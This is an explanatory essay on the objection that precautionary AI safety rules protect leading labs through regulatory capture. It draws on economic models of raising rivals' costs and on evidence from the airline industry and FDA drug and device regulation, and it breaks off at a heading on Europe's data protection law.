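# Do precautionary AI rules protect incumbents? The regulatory capture objection

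## What is the objection, and who makes it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. Since 2023, a mixed group of investors, computer scientists and legal scholars has argued that safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are heading toward capture. In their account, the leading AI companies help write the rules, small companies struggle to comply, and the public gets less competition and little added safety.

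Critics aim the objection mainly at precautionary rules, which apply before anyone has observed the harm they guard against. A lawsuit, by contrast, usually requires that someone has already been harmed. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded one precautionary proposal from a US Senate hearing that May. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Before releasing an AI system to a hundred million people, a company would have to persuade outside scientists that the system's benefits outweigh its harms.

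Many proposals of this kind single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A common way to decide which models count is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means running huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers training at that scale run many thousands of chips at once, which few companies can afford. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but it is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

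A coverage threshold is a level of compute, revenue or spending above which a legal duty applies. Incumbents are companies already established in a market, here chiefly the leading AI labs and the large technology companies. An entrant is a company trying to start competing in that market. Compliance cost is what a company spends, or loses through delay, to obey a rule.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

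An older account of regulation held that governments step in where markets fail, for instance where a factory's smoke harms people who never bought its goods. George Stigler, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, argued instead in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to control entry, and expected the resulting policy to slow the growth of new firms.

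The reasoning is that the companies a rule benefits have a stronger motive to pay attention to it than the consumers who bear its cost. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers one dollar each and gives five companies 20 million dollars each. Hardly any consumers will read the bill to save a dollar, but all five companies will hire lobbyists.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) argues against writing new statutes for new technologies and gives a reason why AI should be especially exposed to regulatory capture. Officials often lack engineers who understand current systems, and even when they have them, the companies hold much of the knowledge of how those systems behave in use. So officials ask the companies, which often recommend what they already do as best practice. A rival with a different design or less money then has to match it, even if no one has been bribed.

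Stigler was describing a tendency, though, and a rule that suits a large company is capture only if the industry's influence has left the public worse off. A crash-test requirement might burden small carmakers more than large ones and still be well worth having.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist of regulation, published the story that AI skeptics like to retell. Baptists in parts of the United States campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also gained from these laws because their lawful competitors had to shut for one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. A politician could please both by voting for the law and talking about morality.

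Yandle wanted to explain which coalitions win. His example also bears on how to design a rule, because a tax on Sunday sales might have cut drinking just as much without giving bootleggers the trade. Economists find the story useful for analyzing particular coalitions, but nobody has systematically confirmed it as a general law of politics.

Both men had in mind something close to classic capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms instead obtain rules that are too weak, badly enforced or absent. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, for example, the US offshore drilling regulator had excused BP and other companies from filing environmental impact statements. People worried about classic capture tend to want fewer or lighter rules, while those worried about corrosive capture want tougher rules and a regulator able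 to enforce them. Commentators who complain of regulatory capture in AI usually mean the classic kind.

Real laws can show signs of both corrosive and classic capture. Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative. He says industry lobbyists softened the text, which looks corrosive, while the remaining duties burdened small advertising firms more than Google or Facebook, which looks classic. He grants that the law gave users real new rights and that all this may have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. His evidence for the uneven burden is a forecast from the California attorney general's office, not a count of firms that left the market.

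### How the objection entered the AI debate

At the same Senate hearing where Marcus spoke, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could take a license away. The agency would set tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.

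Altman was asking for release approval, which means that a government or licensed body must permit a model before its developer releases it. A disclosure rule is much less demanding, because the developer must publish or report safety information but doesn't need anyone's permission. Altman also said that the license was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023, which makes his proposal about as precautionary as a rule can be.

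Asked where to draw the line, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred to list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a novel biological agent. Startups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the line would face lighter rules.

The senators liked Altman. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that he was "night and day compared to other CEOs", a remark quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an early skeptical response. Others were understandably less impressed, because the head of a leading company was asking for a licensing requirement that his company was well placed to meet.

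The witnesses raised the objection themselves. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman warned against burdens that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. Marcus, who also favored licensing, then named regulatory capture. He described a regime that resembles "greenwashing" and achieves nothing, which is corrosive capture, and in which "we just keep out the little players", which is classic capture. Altman's answer to Senator Cory Booker is more awkward for his defenders. Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few providers to control the most advanced models, and Altman saw dangers but also benefits, because a small number of companies is easier to watch. Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman returned to the Senate with a very different emphasis, urging Congress to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake".

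A few weeks after the 2023 hearing, Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the site of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. He changed the setting from Sunday closing to national Prohibition. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) covered that July, he described the Baptists as devout Christians who believed that alcohol was ruining the country, and the bootleggers as criminals who stood to grow rich if it became illegal. In AI, he argued, sincere believers in catastrophe are the Baptists, the companies that would gain from protection are the bootleggers, and the bootleggers win. His evidence was that the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger after the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010. Their growth shows that the law did not shrink them, but the essay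 offers no evidence on whether it helped them grow.

Andreessen also stretches the term "bootlegger" to include researchers and campaigners who are paid to study AI risk. Yandle's bootlegger profits because the rule removes his competition, whereas a salaried researcher profits from public concern whether or not rules keep startups out of the market. Andreessen adds, however, that attacking people's motives is not enough and that the arguments on both sides deserve an answer on their merits.

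Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman at Stanford, raised the objection in October. In remarks to the Australian Financial Review, which OODA Loop relayed, he said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. He was more careful in his own letter in The Batch (2023), a newsletter. He wrote that many people who worry about extinction are sincere, though he found their arguments vague. Others, he wrote, profit from the fear through speaking fees, donations to nonprofits, and campaign contributions to legislators. He also wrote that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would rather not compete with open source, were pressing governments to require licenses for large models.

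Open source here mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Ng argued that a licensing regime would damage these models first. The following month, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he proposed that governments instead regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses a model, rather than the underlying technology.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the objection most bluntly. He told the Financial Times that rival companies were seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", a phrase that Gizmodo repeated in *Meta's AI guy*. In a post on October 29, 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, he blamed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He told researchers who had warned of catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition.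 He predicted that if regulation ended open-source AI, a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. He has since made a similar charge against Anthropic over its report of an AI-driven cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

These critics also have interests. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, Ng runs an investment fund for AI companies, and Meta was giving away its Llama models when LeCun attacked the labs that sold theirs. Meta was also one of the largest technology companies in the world, so incumbents did not all want the same law. Almost everyone on both sides has an interest in the outcome, so that alone is not a good reason to disqualify a speaker.

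### Four claims

People who make the objection usually run four claims together:

- Cost: safety rules cost entrants more than incumbents, relative to what each can afford.
- Shield: coverage thresholds and licenses protect incumbents from competition.
- Motive: some labs promote the risk of catastrophe in order to obtain such rules.
- Waiting: regulators should therefore hold off until they observe harm.

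The "therefore" makes this look like a chain of reasoning, but each claim can be true while the others are false.

A reporting duty might take up a tenth of a startup's legal budget and go unnoticed at a large lab. But if the startup spends a thousand times more on chips than on paperwork, the paperwork still doesn't determine which companies can compete. The shield claim can hold even if costs are the same for every company, since an agency could process applications for free and then grant very few of them.

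Motive is even less connected to whether a law protects the lab. A lab could exaggerate danger in the hope of a protected market and end up with a law that binds only that lab. Or every lab leader could be sincere, and protection could still arise as a side effect of officials asking the best-informed people for advice. Dickinson's reading of the California privacy law is close to this second case, in that the law gave large firms an advantage without anyone acting in bad faith.

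A person could accept the claims about cost, shield and motive and still oppose waiting, because the harm might be too large to undo or because a better-drafted rule would avoid the problem. Dickinson argues for waiting because legislators cannot predict where a technology is going and agencies are slow to revise rules once they have made them. These reasons do not depend on capture, so someone who rejects all three claims could still favor waiting.

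### Two camps

People who fear capture disagree largely about whether regulation should wait. One camp, whose loudest members are venture investors, wants less regulation. A later article from the venture firm a16z portrays consumer and safety groups as a mixture of idealists and opportunists whose work often entrenches incumbents, and presents the firm's own political program as a defense of new companies. Free-market think tanks agree. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a short essay from the R Street Institute, draws on Adam Thierer, an analyst there, for the argument that anxious lawmakers without expertise turn to the big firms and produce "guardrails that double as moats". The essay also attributes the industry's concentration to scarce chips, proprietary data and the difficulty of switching suppliers, none of which depends on safety rules. Thierer has also urged Congress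 to consider preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

Critics who make this objection disagree about what should replace precautionary rules. Dickinson would rely on courts applying the general law of fraud, injury and contract, which is designed to act after the fact. Ng wants good regulation of AI applications, and he spoke well of the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover uses such as sorting job applications. He objected to the reporting duties the Act placed on developers of the underlying models.

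The antimonopoly critics also fear a few dominant companies, but they would rather keep the rules and stop the labs from drafting them. If the problem is that the labs have too much influence over the rules, dropping the rules would leave the labs just as powerful and with fewer duties. Senators of both parties voiced the worries behind this position at the 2023 hearing. Booker, a Democrat, called the concentration of corporate power in technology terrifying. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed bypassing them by letting anyone harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Marcus objected that such cases can take a decade, but Hawley thought the threat of a very large suit would change the companies' behavior well before then.

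Blumenthal wanted antitrust law considered and cautioned that rules can let "the big guys" get bigger, but he warned more sharply about weak enforcement. He had spent twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, and he told the witnesses that even if Congress created ten new agencies, their companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientists of their own.

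## How can a costly rule help the largest companies?

Altman warned the Senate that a burden his company could manage might be too much for a smaller one. The main reason is that many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same however much a company sells. Writing a safety plan and employing someone to answer the regulator's letters are mostly fixed costs. A variable cost, such as paying staff to review one in every thousand chatbot conversations, grows with sales.

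Suppose a rule costs a company F dollars a year plus v dollars for each subscription. A company with q subscriptions then pays F/q + v per subscription. If F is $10 million, the fixed cost is 10 cents per subscription for a company with 100 million subscriptions and $20 for one with 500,000, while v is the same for both.

Compliance costs typically don't depend on how much a company produces, according to *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015). This is roughly true of paperwork, but testing a model with many uses should cost more than testing one with few. A small company may also pay more for the same work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large firms can afford a compliance team, while small ones must hire consultants or build up the expertise from scratch.

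This explains why a small company would dislike the rule, but not why a large one would want it, since the large company would also be $10 million poorer.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can profit at once by raising its rivals' costs, even if none of them closes. Predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up, is more expensive because a large company sells more than its victim and so loses money faster. A mandatory product standard, by contrast, might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator." The paper also cites a court case about an industry-wide wage contract in coal mining. The contract raised costs more for small mines, which depended on labor, than for large companies, which depended on machinery.

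Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. A rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, so they produce less. Some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, which can now charge more for the same output. Its profit is its output multiplied by the gap between price and average cost, so it gains if

Δp > ΔAC

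Here Δp is the rise in the price the dominant firm can charge while selling the same quantity, and ΔAC is the rise in its average cost. In words, the rule must raise the price by more than it raises the firm's cost per unit.

For small changes, the price rise depends on the rivals' extra marginal cost, ΔMC:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η))

The dominant firm's market share is σ. The other two symbols are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε% and the small firms expand their output by η%.

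Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. The bottom of the fraction is then 2, so a rule that adds $2 to the rivals' marginal cost raises the price by $1. If the rule adds 60 cents to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm gains 40 cents a unit. If it adds $1.50, the firm loses 50 cents a unit, even though its rivals' costs rose by more.

In this model, a dominant firm gains only if its rivals' costs rise more than its own and customers are willing to pay the higher price. If customers would all leave at the slightest increase, the firm gains nothing from its rivals' higher costs. People often summarize the result as "a firm gains if its rivals' costs rise more than its own," which omits the second condition.

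*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) showed that the small firms can gain too, because when nobody else can enter the market, the price may rise by enough to more than cover their extra costs. So a startup that is already selling a model may have different interests from one that hasn't been founded yet.

### When everyone's fixed costs rise equally

A rule that adds only fixed costs doesn't change marginal cost, so the surviving small firms have no reason to produce less. It can still raise prices by reducing the number of firms. Hviid and Olczak showed that a company can gain this way even if its own fixed costs rise at least as much as its rivals'.

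In a hypothetical market, each company would earn $400 million a year before fixed costs if there were two companies, $225 million if there were three, and $144 million if there were four. Each company's fixed costs are $150 million a year, so the market has room for three, and each makes a profit of $75 million. One of them then persuades the government to adopt a rule that adds $75 million to every company's fixed costs. Three companies could now only break even, so one leaves, and the remaining two each make a profit of $175 million.

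The largest companies gain only if a competitor leaves the market. If the rule added $50 million to each company's costs and all three stayed, each would be $50 million worse off.

Let π(n) be each company's profit before fixed costs when there are n companies. Hviid and Olczak proved that driving out one rival is profitable whenever π(n−1) − π(n) is greater than π(n) − π(n+1). This condition means that each exit raises the remaining companies' profits by more than the previous exit did, which is true in most standard models of competition among a few firms.

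The company that wants the rule must also be sure that it won't be the one to leave the market. Hviid and Olczak assume that rivals will see a company pushing for a costly rule, conclude that it plans to stay, and leave. A rival with patient investors might stay anyway. Fixed costs must also already limit the number of companies, because where entry is almost free there are always more competitors to drive out.

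Hviid and Olczak warn officials that a company may ask for a burden on itself because it expects it to leave fewer competitors, not because it is public-spirited. But a company that sincerely wanted safer products might ask for the same burden, so officials can't infer the motive from the request alone.

### A worked example

In another hypothetical example, a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million.

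Suppose each company would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit. The duty turns the small company's $5 million profit into a $5 million loss, while the large company's profit falls from $1 billion to $990 million. The small company's founders may never start it, or may need investors to cover losses for longer.

If the large company takes over all the small company's sales at the same profit margin, it recovers only $5 million of the $10 million it spent. To come out ahead, it would have to keep out more than two such companies or raise its prices by slightly more than 0.1% without losing customers. The price increase would not be difficult if the rule has reduced competition.

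Suppose the legislature exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The small company pays nothing and can enter the market. A company just above the line pays about 2% of its revenue, or a fifth of its profit. Its profit therefore drops from $49.9 million to $40.1 million when its revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, and doesn't recover until revenue reaches roughly $600 million.

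A company near the exemption threshold therefore has a reason to hold back sales, split in two, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies with the rule. A sale would be the worst of these results for competition. The exemption removes the obstacle to starting a company but creates a smaller one for mid-sized companies, which may be the most likely to take customers from the leaders.

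A gradual duty avoids the jump. In the last column below, a company pays two cents for every dollar of revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $10 million.

| Annual revenue | Every company pays $10 million | Companies below $500 million exempt | Duty phased in above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% | 0.004% |
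| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A fee is easier to phase in this way than an audit, though a regulator could require less frequent audits from companies near the threshold. The threshold could also be based on training compute instead of revenue, in which case it could apply to a well-funded startup before its first sale.

The gap between real companies is wider than in the example. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annual revenue was over $40 billion by August 2026 and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, both extrapolated from recent months. Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, was below $1 billion at last count. A duty that costs $10 million would take less than 0.025% of OpenAI's revenue but more than 1% of the revenue of any of these smaller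 companies.

### Costs that don't appear on an invoice

Waiting for approval can cost a company more than the paperwork. A startup that spends $5 million a month and waits six months for permission to release its first model has spent $30 million before earning anything. An established lab waiting for the same permission can keep selling its previous model. Delay is especially expensive in AI because models become outdated quickly. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a developer typically spends only a few months among those offering the best performance for the price.

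Legal uncertainty raises the cost of compliance. Companies know roughly what tax law requires and can hire an accountant, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that newer regulatory frameworks are less predictable. If a law requires "reasonable" safeguards and no court has said what those are, a cautious company will buy legal advice and do more than the law requires. A lawsuit costs money even for a company that wins. Hviid and Olczak point out that the winner can rarely recover the time its managers spent on the case, and that rivals sometimes sue for this reason.

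Investors react to a rule before the regulator makes any decision. For example, a startup might need $90 million and have a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $1 billion. The investment is worth $100 million on average, so a bold investor might make it. A one-in-five chance that the regulator will block the startup's model lowers that average to $80 million, and the investor declines. The startup then never applies for permission, so it won't appear in any record of refusals.

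Technical standards can favor a company without costing it anything, as when one lab's existing tests become the best practice that its rivals must match. Some standards would be impossible for some developers to meet. If a rule required developers to be able to switch a model off everywhere, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

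### When the mechanism fails or reverses

The mechanism reverses if the rule covers only the leaders, because it raises their costs but not their rivals'. In the formula above, ΔMC is then zero, so the price doesn't rise (Δp = 0), and the dominant firm pays for the rule out of its own profit. A duty that rises steeply with size has a similar effect.

India's data protection law reserves its heaviest duties for the largest data processors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that uniform duties burden smaller firms more. But the government decides which companies face the heaviest duties, so the protection for small firms depends on officials using that power as intended.

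The mechanism can also fail if customers switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign model or an older one that is good enough for the job. Some rules make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Korinek and Vipra (2024) suggest in *Concentrating Intelligence* that requiring labs to disclose their model architectures could help newcomers catch up, although they add that this might conflict with safety. A certificate from a trusted inspector could also help an unknown startup sell to a hospital that would otherwise choose a well-known company.

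Even where a rule helps the largest companies, the public may be better off. Salop and Scheffman found that the effect on total economic welfare could be positive or negative, and they did not count the accidents that the rule prevents.

### Concentration without regulation

Frontier AI would probably have few developers even without regulation, because training a model has a very large fixed cost and serving each additional customer is cheap by comparison. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A developer can spread the cost of training by selling the same model to programmers, travel agents and hospitals.

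Other inputs are scarce as well. Large technology companies hold data that nobody else can use, and skilled researchers prefer to work where they have access to chips. A lab with the best model can also use it to write code for the next one, which may help the lab extend its lead.

Spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year when Korinek and Vipra wrote. If the cost of a competitive model grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. They could not tell whether the cost or the market would grow faster.

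So far the market has been less closed than this reasoning suggests. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of the work, Vipra and Korinek expected a concentrated market for the most capable models and lively competition among less capable ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though that condition is a significant restriction.

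The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because entry is so expensive. It is more worried about chips and cloud computing, where a few suppliers dominate. An entrant with money can at least find chips to rent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

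A rule's effect is the difference between the market with the rule and the same market without it, which wouldn't be full of small frontier labs either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The illustrative $10 million duty would have added 0.2% to the bill of a company trying to match that. It would change the number of frontier labs only if some company was already within $10 million a year of giving up. Costs have risen a great deal since 2024. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

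The same duty is a heavier burden for companies behind the frontier. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, so a duty costing $10 million would equal 7% of that. Denain and Wu raise the possibility that following is also getting cheaper relative to leading, though they have data on only three companies and consider the evidence inconclusive. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and much of the rest went into finding out what works. A follower can skip some of that work. If following does get cheaper, a fixed duty will become a larger share of a follower's costs.

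Vipra and Korinek conclude that the leading developers may need more regulation, perhaps like that applied to electricity companies, because the market naturally tends toward concentration and customers with few alternatives cannot discipline a company by leaving. They also accept that compliance has substantial fixed costs and can entrench the leaders. They propose that competition authorities work with other regulators while the rules are still being written.

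## What happened to competition when other industries were licensed or regulated?

Economists can show in theory that a costly rule might help incumbents, but the size of the effect depends on how many competitors the rule keeps out and for how long. The best evidence comes from industries where a government imposed, changed or lifted a rule and researchers could compare the results. None of these industries is much like frontier AI. There were a few dozen airlines, for example, and millions of apps in Google's app store.

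### Forty years without a new major airline

From 1938 to 1978 the US government's Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. It approved none of the 79 applications it received to start a trunk airline, meaning one that served the major cities. It wanted to protect the existing airlines from competition, according to *Deregulation*, a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law let the 16 trunk airlines of 1938 keep their routes automatically. Mergers had reduced them to 11 by the late 1970s, although traffic had grown by about 15% a year.

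The Board had to judge whether "public convenience and necessity" required another airline. Even an established trunk airline had to show that entering a competitor's route wouldn't harm the competitor. As a result, according to Borenstein and Rose (2014) in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, a single airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes in 1958, and two airlines together had at least 90% on another 57. The Board admitted some small carriers to serve minor cities, but they still had less than a tenth of domestic traffic in 1978.

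The Board did not control flights within a single state, so economists could compare their fares with regulated ones. In the mid-1960s the lowest fare from Boston to Washington was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California, charged $11.43 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a trip just 59 miles shorter. Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, used that airline's experience to estimate what the trunk airlines would have charged without the Board. GAO's auditors checked his method, modified it and extended it to 1969 through 1974. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* estimated that actual fares were 22% to 52% too high, costing passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

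GAO presented these figures as rough estimates. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978) reported that opponents of deregulation thought the comparison unfair because the California airlines flew short, busy routes and had no duty to serve small towns.

The protected airlines had profit margins of only 3% to 4%, according to Ascik. They couldn't compete by cutting fares, so they added flights, and by the early 1970s more than half of their seats were empty. Passengers paid heavily for the protection, but the airlines spent most of what they gained on flying empty seats. An incumbent's low profits are therefore poor evidence that a rule isn't protecting it.

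Congress abolished the controls in 1978. Forty-seven new airlines had joined the 23 older ones by 1984, but only seven of the newcomers were still flying in 1990. Borenstein and Rose tracked competition on each route with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal competitors. The index averaged about 0.55 across routes in 1980, 0.41 in 1986 and around 0.46 between 2008 and 2011. Some of the gain in competition lasted, but mergers, frequent flyer programs and the dominance of single airlines at large hub airports reversed a good part of it.

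Deregulation's effect on fares is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The average fare per mile fell by 6% after inflation between 1978 and 1984, according to GAO, but fares had been falling about as fast in the decade before deregulation. Borenstein and Rose also compared fares in 2011 with what the Board's old formula would have produced. Actual fares were 26% lower, which they estimated saved consumers about $31 billion that year. However, the old formula assumed that planes were 55% full, and in 2011 they were 83% full. Adjusting the formula for fuller planes eliminates the whole gain. That adjustment probably understates the benefit of deregulation, since price competition was expected to fill the planes.

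Airline safety regulation was separate from economic regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration certified aircraft, pilots and mechanics both before and after 1978, and the 47 new airlines entered under its rules. Borenstein and Rose found little evidence that economic and safety regulation affected each other much. For AI, the airline case is therefore strong evidence against letting an agency decide whether a market needs another company, but weak evidence against requiring every company to pass a safety test.

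Congress controlled entry to the airline industry partly for safety. After a series of fatal crashes in the 1930s, it concluded that airlines had to be financially stable to be safe, and that competition should therefore be reduced. A legislature could draw a similar conclusion from Altman's remark to Senator Booker that a small number of AI companies is easier to watch. An AI agency with a duty to keep the leading labs financially healthy would have the same reason to refuse newcomers as the Civil Aeronautics Board had.

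Lifting such a control probably wouldn't bring in 47 frontier labs, though, because a new lab needs billions of dollars' worth of computing before it has a competitive product, while a new airline could start with a few planes and routes.

### Drug approval can favor large companies without capture

The economist Mary Olson found that large drug companies tended to get faster decisions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, even after allowing for clinical factors and the priority the agency had given each drug. In an earlier study, Lacy Glenn Thomas found that innovation fell more at small companies than at large ones after a 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

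Stigler would have inferred capture from results like these. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who discusses both studies, used a mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (2004) to show that a regulator with no favorites would produce the same pattern.

The agency in his model cares about its reputation for keeping people safe. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and a later recall doesn't repair it. The agency therefore watches the trial results come in, keeps updating its estimate of the danger, and approves the drug once the estimate is low enough that waiting for more data is no longer worthwhile. Patients who want the drug make waiting costly. The agency's remaining uncertainty after a review of length t is

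S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Here s is the agency's uncertainty before the review, and σ² measures how noisy the trial results are. A newcomer starts with a higher s because the agency doesn't know the drug or how careful the company is.

Suppose the agency's initial uncertainty, s, is 2 for a newcomer and 1 for a company it knows well, with σ² equal to 1 and time measured in years. In a simplified version of Carpenter's rule, the agency approves an acceptable drug when its uncertainty falls to 0.5. The familiar company then waits one year and the newcomer waits a year and a half, even if their drugs are equally safe. In Carpenter's full model, a familiar company can keep its advantage despite a somewhat worse than average safety record, because the agency knows what to expect from it.

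The first drug for a disease also has a shorter wait than the second, because more people press the agency for a decision on it. If two drugs would each cure half of the patients who take them, the first cures 50 patients out of 100, and the second can cure only 25 of the 50 who remain. The later drug can wait longer even if it is better, as long as the improvement isn't too large.

Carpenter's paper contains no new data, and he assumes that companies submit drugs at a steady rate, though a slow review would discourage some from applying. He also doesn't prove that the FDA is free of capture, and in his model a company's political influence and its early arrival reinforce each other. He proposes testing whether large companies' advantage shrinks or vanishes once researchers account for how many applications each company has made before. If it does, familiarity is the better explanation.

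This weakens a common step in the objection to AI rules. Critics can't conclude that the leading labs captured an approval system just because it favors them. The difference may not matter to a startup at the back of the queue, which waits just as long under an honest regulator as under a captured one. Insulating the agency from politics wouldn't help the startup much.

The familiarity effect would probably carry over to an agency that approved AI models, since it would soon know the habits of a few large labs very well. The advantage of being first is less certain to carry over. A drug treats one disease, whose sufferers may stop lobbying once they have a treatment, but a general-purpose model has no such group. No one has as much experience with AI models as the FDA has with drugs. The FDA received more than 10,000 applications for new drugs between 1950 and the time of Carpenter's paper.

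### The first medical device of its kind waits longer

Medical devices, which the same agency regulates, show the opposite pattern for pioneers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern compared the first device in each new category with the first one to follow it, using devices approved between 1977 and 2007. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Stern estimated that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

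A device's technical novelty explained little of the delay. It helped when the agency published objective guidelines on how it would evaluate that kind of product. In an earlier version of the work, covered in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, approval times for four types of device fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months after the agency issued guidance. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they are less able to afford the wait.

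She suggests that drugs are fairly uniform and the agency has regulated them for decades, while devices vary a great deal. Frontier AI looks more like devices, because developers and governments are still working out how to test it. The leading labs would often be the pioneers, spending months teaching the regulator how to evaluate a new kind of model. Their competitors would benefit, so the approval process would partly work against the incumbents. But a startup with an unusual design would also be a pioneer, with less money to get through the wait.

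*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides more direct evidence on what happens when approval gets easier. It compares established types of medical device that the FDA moved into categories with lighter requirements against types whose rules didn't change. Innovation rose in the types that were moved, most of all among smaller companies with little experience of regulation, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths.

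Rogers distinguishes down-regulation, a move to less demanding requirements, from deregulation, which goes a step further. Down-regulation led to a 600% increase in entry by companies that had never submitted a device and a fivefold increase in incumbents' entry into the affected products. Deregulation increased entry by new companies by 72% and had no effect on incumbents.

This is about the best evidence available that approval requirements keep small companies out, and supporters of AI licensing should take it seriously. But the agency relaxed the rules only for devices it had watched for years and considered reasonably safe, so the finding of no extra injuries might not hold for a product with no track record. Entrants also needed less money than a frontier lab does. Removing an approval requirement brings in many companies when approval is a large part of the cost of entry, and for a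 frontier model it would be a much smaller part unless approval caused a long delay.

Evidence about newer device rules in Europe is thinner. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review article, notes that until 2026 the claim that delays under the European Union's rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. One new contribution is an economic model based on patents. A patent's term runs from the filing date, so every month of assessment shortens the period in which a company can sell its device without imitators. AI developers face a comparable loss because their models go out of date quickly.

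### Europe's data protection law

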